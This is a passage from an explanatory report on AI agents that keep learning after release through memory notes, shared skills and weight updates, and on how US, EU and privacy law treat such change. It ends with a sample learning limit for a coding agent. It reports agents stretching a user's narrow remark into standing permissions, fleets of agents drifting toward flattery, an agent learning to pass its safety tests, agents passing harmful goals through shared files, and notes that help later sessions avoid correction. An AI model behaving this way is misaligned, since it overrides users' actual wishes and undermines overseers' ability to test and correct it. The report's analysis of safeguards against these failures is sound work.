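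Sharing procedures helped every model, though DeepSeek's gain was negligible. Also sharing preferences made three of the four models score lower than they did with their own memory, even though the software labelled other people's preferences as hints. In separate tests, shared procedures raised the share of correct steps on websites by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points and the success rate in services such as delivery and travel by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

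This supports separating personal preferences from general know-how inside a memory store, which a rule based only on whether the model's weights change would not do. But Hu and colleagues measured usefulness, and a procedure without personal details can still be unsafe. For example, "Update the test when it doesn't match the code" would pass their filter. A rule that covers only an official memory feature could also miss other shared files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed those goals on through shared files.

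A company could settle the question by building a skill file from ordinary work and giving it to agents whose users contributed nothing to it. If those agents skipped more safety checks than agents without the file, the company would need to test the file before sharing it, not just correct mistakes afterwards. If they were just as careful across many kinds of work, ordinary review would probably be enough.

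### Private weights for one expert

Suppose a security researcher has a model whose weights learn from the researcher's work. The model may become much better at breaking into computers, and the people whose computers are at risk have not agreed to that. A rule based only on how many users a change reaches would still treat this as harmless personalisation, because the change reaches only the researcher, who has agreed to it.

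Companies are working towards weights of this kind. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the founders of the start-up Engram, the company describes its models as "always training" and aims to teach them the context of a particular job. Engram is describing its own work to an investor, so the interview is better evidence of its aim than of its results.

For now, the cost of running a model favours large organisations. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. One person with a full private set of weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. Adapters are much cheaper but, as Transformer notes, too limited to teach a model an unrelated subject.

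Testing is easier here than for most personal agents because there are few such models, so running a few thousand prompts on each could be worthwhile. A tester could compare the released model, the same model with notes from the researcher's work, and a version trained on that work. The tester would give all three dangerous tasks from inside and outside the researcher's field. If only the trained version gained abilities outside the field or refused less often, that would support stricter rules for weights than for notes. If the notes had the same effects, where the agent stores what it learns would matter less than what it can now do.

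### A million agents that drift the same way

In the last case, every agent has its own readable notes and no weights change. Each agent's change looks small and personal, but all the agents become slightly more flattering. This could happen because they use the same model and the same instructions for writing memories. In the memory experiments, notes about kindness shifted every Claude model in the same direction.

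Conversation can strengthen the effect. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, agents tend to repeat or assume things about a user, and the user's replies then reinforce the stored profile. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that harms to individuals can add up to social ones, such as echo chambers and polarisation. Patel, by contrast, expects AI systems to become more varied as they learn from different experiences. Both are predictions, and each could be right about different traits.

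A provider could test this with 1,000 randomly chosen users who agree to take part. It would ask each user's agent the same questions with and without its memory, then repeat the test six months later. The test without memory is needed because a new model could also change everyone's answers. If individual changes typically vary by 10 percentage points, the average across 1,000 users would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the test could detect a common shift of one point.

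The provider should look at the spread as well as the average, because the average might not change if half the agents became flattering and the other half harshly critical.

If the changes mostly cancelled out across users and few were large, rules for individual memories might be enough. A common shift would mean that the provider had in effect changed the product for everyone, so the shift should meet the same standard as an update to the shared model. The provider could correct it by changing the memory instructions once, which would be better than asking a million users to edit their notes.

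## What do existing laws say about systems that learn after release?

Most product rules assume that a product stays much the same after purchase. Medical software was an early exception, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for approving changes to it in advance. Newer AI laws apply to agents more directly but deal with learning in only a few sentences. None of these laws sets different rules for personalisation and general capability. Whether a rule covers a change usually depends on something else, such as the product's purpose, the computing power used in training or whether the stored data is about a person.

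### Approving a device's changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA. For software that learns, this could mean a new application every time the manufacturer retrains it. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

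The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

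The description also has to state whether the change will be automatic or require a person to act, how often updates will happen, and whether the change is global (the same on every device) or local (different between hospitals or patients). The FDA's August 2025 edition has the same three parts, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that it keeps these distinctions. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

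### A ventilator that adapts to each hospital

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings to a healthcare provider, who then programs the machine. When the FDA first authorises the software, the manufacturer has too little data on patients with a particular condition. It plans to retrain the model once it has more data and to tune the model to the patients at each site.

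In the description of modifications, the manufacturer says it wants to improve two settings, tidal volume (the air in each breath) and minute volume (the air breathed per minute). It also sets a target for how much the recommendations may vary. Because the change is local, the manufacturer has to explain how a site differs from others and why that justifies a different model there.

The protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software. The manufacturer keeps its test data away from the people and software doing the training. It states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, and which parts of the software may change. It compares each new version with the original device and the previous version. In this example, it also checks the recommendations against patients' outcomes and any adverse events. If a version fails, the manufacturer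 records the failure and does not install it.

For the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers what could go wrong, including bias. For example, settings that are better for patients with the condition might be worse for other patients at the same hospital.

In the first version of the example, the new model passes. The manufacturer installs it only at the sites it suits, updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local experience, and doesn't need to apply again. In the second version, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer for each patient. This departs from the protocol, so the manufacturer needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change to the model. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA can ask a court to seize the devices or stop their sale.

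The FDA is at least as strict about local changes as global ones. If anything, a manufacturer has more to explain about a local change, because it has to justify each difference between sites as well as show that the new version is safe. This conflicts with the idea that a change needs less checking if it reaches fewer people, but a mistake in a ventilator can kill a patient even if it affects no one else.

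### Slow decline and unexpected abilities

Comparing every version with the original also addresses the slow decline that frequent tests can miss. In another of the FDA's examples, a patient monitor sounds an alarm when someone's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies, so it limits how far the monitor's sensitivity may fall below the original device's.

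Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies, updates may score at most two percentage points below it, and each update loses 1.5 points. The first update passes at 88.5%. The second fails at 87%, although it would have passed if it had been compared with the first update instead.

In a variation on this example, retraining leaves the monitor's alarms as good as before but also gives it an unplanned ability to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, and the FDA concludes that the manufacturer must submit a new application because the plan included no way to test predictions. It is less clear what a manufacturer should do if it finds a new ability and does not want to advertise it. This second case would matter more for a coding agent that has become better at breaking into servers.

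The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A ventilator manufacturer can list such changes, but the provider of a general-purpose agent can't, because the agent may learn something different from every user. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work on medical devices that called for standard tests while a device is learning, but that approach has the same problem.

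The FDA is also cautious about fully automatic learning. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it describes them as more complex, suggests setting boundaries on what the updates can do, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first.

Parts of the procedure would still be useful for agents. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they can return a device to an earlier version and whether users can decline an update. It also asks how a manufacturer that reuses its test data will avoid learning too much about it, which is the same problem as CodeBot learning to pass its safety tests.

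### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and some medical uses. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many of these systems, including recruitment tools, the provider carries out the check itself.

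Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

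Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' decisions. The provider could document that the agent will adjust its rankings every month, within stated limits on accuracy and bias. Adjustments within those limits would not need a new assessment. If the agent began to score applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, the provider would need a new assessment and might also face the Act's ban on most emotion recognition at work.

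Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. If the agent slightly favours graduates of one university, recruiters will interview and hire more of them, and the agent will learn from a record in which those graduates look more successful. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain.

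These provisions cover changes to an AI system, not only to its model. A note in a recruitment agent's shared memory that led it to reject older applicants could therefore count as a substantial modification, even though no weights changed. The definition also does not depend on how many customers a change reaches. In these respects, the Act is closer to Pacchiardi and colleagues' focus on behaviour than to a rule based on whether the weights changed.

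Responsibility is harder to assign when a system changes at a customer's site. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An employer that deliberately retrains the recruitment agent clearly changes it. If the agent instead learns from staff choices during ordinary use, the employer has a good argument that the provider made the change by designing the agent to learn that way.

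In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

Most assistants and coding agents are not high-risk systems, but the models inside them fall under a separate part of the AI Act. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations of training), the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

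According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, the Commission treats further training by the original provider after release, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's existing duties continue, and it has to keep its documentation up to date, but an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not by itself create a new model with new duties.

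Another company that changes the model can become a provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the change takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP for others, if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it.

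A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a company takes a model with 100 billion weights that needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and trains an adapter for each of its users on a million tokens of that user's work. Each adapter takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶, or 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (Training an adapter takes somewhat less than the formula gives, so this is a generous estimate.) The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 5.6 million times as much. A company that updated one user's adapter every day would reach it in about 15,000 years.

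If the updates count together, however, one update for each of a million users amounts to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of the threshold. With weekly updates, the company would pass the threshold in the sixth week.

The Commission's FAQ refers to the computing power of "the modification or fine-tuning" and gives no rule for adding up separate modifications. Freshfields describes the underlying test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under that test, there is little reason to add up the computing power used to train a million separate adapters, because no single model has received all that training. The case for adding is much stronger when a company keeps updating one shared model, because each update builds on the last. Otherwise the company could avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

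For most models, a company that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But for a model with systemic risk, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### What computing power misses

The threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of what an agent has learned. Writing a note takes no training compute, so Mistral Large could more than double its success with bank customers without getting closer to the threshold. Mint's column on self-evolving AI argues that small models that keep training their weights could also become far more capable than their size suggests and still escape scrutiny.

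In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect measure, but calls it the most suitable approach for now because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If someone noticed that a small model had become dangerous through learning, the Commission could use this power to act against it.

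The guidelines are not binding either. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Each case also needs its own assessment, so a company whose small update produced a large new capability could not be sure that the one-third figure would protect it. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

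### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

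The law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This is flexible, but developers have an obvious reason to set a high threshold, since each substantially modified version requires a new report. A developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor reported doing with Composer, would have to publish nearly five reports a day if it treated every version as substantially modified. If it treated none of them that way, the model could change a great deal without a new report.

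Unlike the EU's rule for modifiers, SB 53 counts computing power cumulatively, so the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model that starts at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²² in each update would become a frontier model after 1,000 updates, or about seven months at one update every five hours.

SB 53's reporting rule concerns the model, so changes to a user's memory store would probably never trigger it, even if they made the agent very careless. The law's duty to report critical safety incidents could still apply, but only after an incident had occurred.

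New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it appears to apply to modified models under much the same conditions. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Correcting and erasing what an agent has learned

The difference between memory and weights matters most in privacy law. Loomba and Leong, two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that companies usually keep saved memories in searchable storage. A regulator may therefore treat these memories like any other database of personal information, which the company must let people see, correct and delete. Information in a model's weights is much harder to find.

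The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks an agent to find a bakery that sells good sponge cake for a friend. If the agent then notes that the user no longer has the allergy, that note is inaccurate personal data. California's privacy law also gives people a right to correction and covers inferences that a company uses to profile them, so the right can apply to an agent's conclusions about a user as well as to what the user said.

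This right could apply to some of the failures in the memory experiments. The note "does not want to be asked for confirmation", for example, is false because the user meant only small deletions. The user could ask the provider to correct it, but only after finding it. The right would not help where accurate notes made agents less careful.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. The company can delete an entry from a memory store, but it also has to deal with copies in summaries and old chats. It can also delete a personal adapter, but this may not be enough with a method like OPPU.

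Whether the right extends to a shared model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, said that a trained model is not always anonymous. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, including through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, to delete the model.

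A provider that receives one person's deletion request is unlikely to retrain a large model from scratch. It can remove the conversation from future training data and block the model from repeating the information, but blocking does not change the model's weights. Regulators have not settled how far a provider must go. California amended its privacy law in 2024 so that personal information can include what an AI system is able to output, so providers face the same difficulty there.

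China has considered a stricter consent rule for services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Its December 2025 draft rules would have prohibited providers from training models on users' interactions without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Separate consent means that the provider asks about training specifically instead of including it in general terms of service. A default like ChatGPT's, where training is on until the user turns it off, would not have met that standard. The final 2026 rules may differ from the draft, so a provider would have to check whether they include the same condition.

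### Duties for one user's agent and for everyone's

The table compares how the rules treat a change that reaches one user or site with a change that reaches everyone.

| Rule | A change for one user or site | A change for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer justifies the local difference, then tests and monitors the change | The manufacturer tests and monitors the change |
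| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider reassesses the system if the change is substantial and unplanned | The same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Notes don't count, and one user's adapter is far below the one-third threshold | The original provider keeps its duties, and another company gains some above the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | A memory store probably triggers no report | The developer publishes a report if it decides the model is substantially modified |
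| GDPR | The company corrects or erases stored personal data when the person has a right to this | The company needs a legal basis for training on personal data, and erasure from weights remains unsettled |
| China's 2025 draft | Separate consent before training on the user's conversations | The same, from every user whose conversations the provider trains on |

For high-risk systems and medical devices, the rules are about equally strict whether the system adapts to one user or changes the model everyone shares. For general-purpose models, the computing threshold and SB 53 barely apply to personal agents, however much their behaviour changes. Privacy law protects the user's information in both cases, but an agent can comply with it fully and still act unsafely.

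### Who pays when a customer's agent causes harm?

In the Mint column, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal argues that the law should limit a developer's responsibility for an AI model as it limited a power company's responsibility for electricity. Early household wiring gave people shocks and started fires, but the law did not hold the power company responsible for anything beyond the meter. Under the proposal, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive later learning. Once it had, the business that deploys the model would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that it would have to pay even if it had taken every precaution.

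The column describes a hypothetical law firm whose model learns from every opinion its lawyers write and every correction a partner makes. The model could become very good at finding legal loopholes, including ones criminals could use. The firm chose the training material and profits from the result. Strict liability would give it a strong reason to be careful.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because electricity doesn't change according to what people plug in. A developer decides how its agent learns, what the agent writes down and how widely it applies a lesson. A customer could hardly have prevented the Claude models from turning a remark about small chores into a standing rule, but the developer could have changed the instructions for writing notes.

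The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Someone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, so a customer who deliberately retrains a model may be liable for harm it causes.

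The directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal files. If a bad note led an agent to send a company's money to the wrong account, the company could not claim under the directive. Its contract with the provider would probably determine who bore the loss, and providers usually write those contracts to limit what they owe.

Even the rule in Mint's column would leave courts with a difficult question of fact. Suppose a hospital's model keeps learning from its doctors and then helps someone poison a patient. The developer would be responsible if its safeguards were too weak to survive ordinary learning, but the hospital would be responsible if the safeguards were adequate and the model learned the dangerous knowledge there. The weakened safeguards and the new knowledge would both be changes to the same weights, and investigators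 have no reliable way to separate them.

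## How is a learning limit written for an agent?

The law mostly leaves companies to decide what their assistants and coding agents may learn. A company sets these rules with a learning limit, a stated restriction on what an agent may learn, from whom, where the software keeps it and whom it may affect. "We don't train on your conversations" is a narrow learning limit. An agent could follow it and still save a note about a user, share the note with the user's colleagues and keep it for years.

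### What a limit has to settle

A usable limit has eight parts.

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whose words and which files the agent may learn from | A web page plants an instruction |
| Content | What kinds of thing the agent may save | The agent stores a password |
| Place | Where the software keeps it | A second copy survives after the user deletes the first |
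| Scope | Whose agents may use it, and for which tasks | A remark about scratch files affects payments |
| Expiry | When it lapses | A preference outlasts the user's change of mind |
| Promotion | Who may approve sharing it more widely | One developer's habit becomes the team's rule |
| Tests | What a lesson must pass before anyone shares it | A useful procedure makes agents less careful |
| Rollback | How to remove it and repair its effects | The note goes, but the faulty code it led to stays |

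The FDA's change plans cover several of these parts, but a limit for a general-purpose agent has to restrict kinds of change instead of listing specific changes.

Scope needs the most care because it covers situations as well as people. Software can keep Anna's notes from Ben by checking a user ID, but it can't easily determine whether Anna's remark about one task applies to the next.

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents usually left the context of the user's remark out of their notes. The notes were about two levels broader than the user's instruction on a five-level scale, which ran from permission for one action on one occasion to permission for irreversible actions affecting other people. When a user asked for speed on a single chore, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that chore. A limit could therefore require a separate field for the context, and the software could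 reject any permission note that leaves it blank.

An agent may not respect the context even when its note records it correctly, so the context field corrects only mistakes in writing the note. One group of tasks involved carrying out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with its own note, and equally often with a transcript of exactly what the user said.

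A single expiry date for everything would also work badly. Abbas and colleagues point out that people expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, reflect a new company policy next week and keep the abilities someone tested last month. A permission to skip confirmation might reasonably last a few days, while a fact about a codebase stays valid until the code changes.

Someone also has to decide which rules govern the memory store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes fixed rules, decisions a language model makes at the time, and rules the system learns from feedback. It favours learned rules as a route to self-improving agents. But if users reward an agent for interrupting them less, a system that learns its own rules might keep every permission and drop the warnings, so the limit has to be kept where the agent's learning can't change it.

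According to the same paper, systems with several stores often don't specify which copy counts when two disagree. One sentence can settle this, such as "A file that the team has reviewed always overrides a private note."

### Ranking who decides

Companies and researchers have published several documents that restrict what an AI system may become. Most were not written as learning limits, and they specify some of the eight parts much better than others.

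*Personalisation within bounds*, a 2023 proposal by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, has three tiers, with the law above the provider and the provider above the user. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had a similar order. Developers and users could change defaults such as tone, but not the rules OpenAI reserved for itself.

Microsoft took the same approach in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its MAI models, published in September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the draft gives top priority to absolute constraints on matters such as weapons of mass harm and child safety. Next are the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), followed by the user's preferences.

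A ranking determines whose instruction the agent follows when two conflict, but many bad notes don't conflict with any instruction. If a user tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation and the operator has no policy on this, the preference is allowed at every tier. The ranking doesn't determine how broadly the agent may record the preference, how long the note lasts or which other users' agents may read it.

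Microsoft also has guidelines for designers of AI products, and three deal directly with change over time. Designers should personalise a product by learning from what the user does, "limit disruptive changes when updating and adapting the AI system's behaviors", and tell the user when the system "adds or updates its capabilities".

This is good advice for a coding agent, which shouldn't switch a project's formatting halfway through because of one remark. But it wouldn't cover some of the worst failures. An agent that becomes slightly more flattering every week never makes a disruptive change, and because flattery isn't a capability, the designer would have nothing to announce.

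### Rules for the model itself

Other restrictions apply to the model's own conduct. Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, as Digital Trends describes it, a model may not resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers. If it can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, so it doesn't describe the models people use now. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version before the end of 2026.

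The rule against expanding goals is relevant to memory, but it is hard to apply without defining an expanded goal. In the memory experiments, Claude models turned "you should prioritize speed here" into a standing goal in most of their notes. Under a strict reading that is an expanded goal, but a lenient reader could call it a clumsy record of what the user wanted. A company that adopted the rule would have to say which reading it meant before anyone could test for violations.

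Microsoft's position on self-improvement similarly lacks a measurable threshold at which a system would have to stop. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, calls for AI "within limits" and with real restrictions on its autonomy. He writes that people will have to contain and align a self-improving system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he accepts that keeping control will mean giving up some capability.

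Suleyman also told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*) that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help improve themselves. "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should," he said. The two positions can be consistent if the limit concerns how a system improves and who can stop it. But that limit then depends on details the essay doesn't supply, such as which changes need a person's approval.

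Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses in training, relies more on judgement. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values to imposing strict rules, but it accepts that rules make sense when, among other cases, "the costs of errors are severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical". By that standard, changes to the shared model need firm rules, while the agent can use its judgement about whether to save a user's taste in variable names.

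The constitution gives human oversight priority over Claude's other values for now. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct such faults before they spread. An agent that wrote notes to help later sessions avoid correction would undermine that oversight, even if it were confident that its current values were right. Anthropic also says that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user asks, so a user's approval wouldn't make such notes acceptable.

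Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. It also gives a reason to be careful about training a model to obey narrow rules. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help them, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Training a rule such as "never save a permission" into the weights could have a similar side effect. Developers don't need to take that risk where ordinary software can enforce the rule.

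### A number for one person's influence

A provider that trains the shared model on conversations might want to promise that no single user can change it much. Differential privacy can express that limit as a number. Researchers developed it to hide whether a dataset includes a particular person. If nobody can tell from the finished model whether the provider trained on Anna's conversations, then those conversations can't have changed it much.

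Let *D* be the data from all users, and *D*′ the same data without anything from Anna. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different models. A training procedure *A* has user-level differential privacy with parameter *ε* if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. It must hold whichever user takes Anna's place. "User-level" means that *D*′ leaves out everything from that person, not just one message. Practical methods also allow a very small probability, *δ*, that the bound fails.

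At *ε* = 1, the factor *e*^*ε* is about 2.72. Suppose *S* contains every model that would recommend a certain unsafe software package, and the chance of ending up with such a model is 1 in 1,000 without Anna's data. Whatever Anna writes, she can raise that chance to at most 2.72 in 1,000. The bound is looser for outcomes that were already uncertain. If the chance was 50% without her data, her data could raise it to as much as 82%.

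To limit what the shared model learns from any one person, the training software calculates how each user's data would change the model's weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The noise also hides lessons that only a few people could have taught, such as how to work with a rare programming language.

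The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. For *k* people, the factor is *e*^(*kε*), which is about 22,000 for ten people at *ε* = 1. If ten users praised the unsafe package, the 1 in 1,000 chance could become a near certainty without breaking the guarantee. One person with ten accounts could do the same unless the provider noticed that the accounts belonged to the same person.

This is how differential privacy is supposed to work, since a provider that trains on user data wants the model to learn what many people have in common. But the method therefore offers little protection when many people teach the model something harmful. It would not have prevented the updated GPT-4o from learning to flatter, because many users approved of flattery.

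Repeated training weakens the promise too. Under the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* add up, so ten releases at *ε* = 1 that all use Anna's data give a total of 10. The factor for Anna alone is then the same 22,000. At one release every five hours, ten releases would take about two days. More careful accounting can give a lower total for some methods, but the total still rises with each release. A limit should therefore set *ε* for a period such as a year, not just for one training run.

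None of this is useful for Anna's own memory store. There, one person's influence is supposed to be large.

### A number for how far behaviour has moved

Barez's proposal that a model stay within a measurable distance of the tested version needs a definition of distance. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily someone could tell from the new version's answers that they didn't come from the old one. If the old version refuses a request with probability *p* and the new version with probability *q*, the divergence of new from old is

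*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

If a model's refusals of requests for malware fall from 98% to 90%, the divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.98) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.02), or about 0.084 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The model would then give five times as many harmful answers to these requests.

A limit on the average divergence can miss this. If requests for malware make up 1% of the test and nothing else has changed, the average is only 0.00084. A fall from 98% to 97.4% on every request would give the same average. If the model stopped refusing completely on one request in a thousand, the average would be about 0.004. A company with a limit of 0.01 would approve all three changes.

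The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. The same fall from 98% to 90% gives 0.084 when the new version is measured from the old, but 0.051 when the old is measured from the new. With a limit of 0.06 for this category, the update would fail the first way and pass the second, so whoever writes the limit has to specify which version comes first. Improvements also increase the divergence. If refusals of malware requests rose from 98% to 100%, the change would use 0.02 nats of the limit, even though the model had become safer.

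For an agent that learns through notes, the tester has to load those notes, or the measured drift will be zero.

Abbas and colleagues handle the averaging problem better by separating failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a mistaken refund, from severe ones that people can rank but not sensibly price, such as a dangerous medical error. A company may weigh the first kind against the system's benefits. Each kind of severe failure has its own cap on how often it may happen, and good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it.

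With a 3% cap on harmful answers about malware, the drop from 98% to 90% would fail immediately. But capping each category requires more testing. Detecting a drop that large takes about 135 prompts per version, so 50 categories would need 6,750. At the usual 5% rate of false alarms, two or three categories would also appear to have changed in every round when nothing had, and the company would have to retest them. Any category that nobody thought of would still have no cap.

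### A one-page limit for a coding agent

A company with several development teams could write the following limit for its coding agent. The numbers are only examples.

| Part | Rule | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The agent may learn from its user, the project's reviewed files and the results of its own commands. A note based on outside text, such as a web page, needs the user's approval. | Software labels the source, but the agent can blur it by rewriting the text |
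| Content | The agent may save preferences, project facts and procedures, but no passwords or access keys. Every permission names an action and the place or task it covers. | Software checks for keys and blank fields, and the model must fill the fields in truthfully |
| Place | Notes go into one folder per user and project. The weights of every model the agent uses stay fixed between approved releases. | Software |
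| Scope | A note reaches only the user it came from, in the same project, and only the situations it describes. Reviewed team files override private notes. | Software separates users and projects, and the model judges situations and conflicts |
| Expiry | Permissions lapse after 7 days, project facts after 28 days without use, and preferences after six months. | Software, if the model has chosen the right category |
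| Promotion | A project maintainer approves anything that goes to the team. A release board approves any training. The agent can approve neither. | Software and people |
| Tests | Agents whose users didn't contribute try the lesson on new tasks. Each serious failure has its own cap, such as hiding at most 5% of broken safeguards. | People, using automated tests |
| Rollback | The software keeps 90 days of earlier notes, shared files and weights, and records which notes each session loaded. | Software, with people to repair the damage |
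| Changes to these rules | Only the security team can edit them. Neither the agent nor feedback from users can. | Software |

The correction about `make check` is clearly within the limit because it comes from the user, describes one project and stays in that project. Four harder events show where the limit holds and where it depends on the agent.

### A developer's preference

A developer tells the agent, "You don't need to ask before deleting files in the scratch folder." The agent tries to save the note "User doesn't want to be asked for confirmation." The software rejects the note because it doesn't name an action or a place.

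The agent tries again and fills in "delete files" and "anywhere". A check for blank fields would now accept the note. The software could instead show the user a short summary, "May delete without asking, anywhere, for 7 days", and ask whether it is right. This takes a few seconds, and most users would notice the mistake.

A better solution is to have the tool that deletes files check the permission itself and block any deletion outside the scratch folder unless the user confirms it. The agent may still misread the note, but it can't delete files outside that folder without the user's confirmation. Abbas and colleagues recommend the same separation for customer service, where an assistant may write the explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing one.

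This works for deletions because software can compare file paths. It doesn't work for a preference such as "keep your explanations short", which could lead the agent to leave out a warning. It also doesn't help if the agent skips an optional safety check, unless the company requires the check.

### A skill worth sharing

The agent works out a good way to deal with tests that fail only occasionally. It runs the failing test alone, then with the other tests in random order, and compares the results. This is a procedure, so the agent may save it for its own user. After the procedure has helped several times, the developer proposes it for the whole team.

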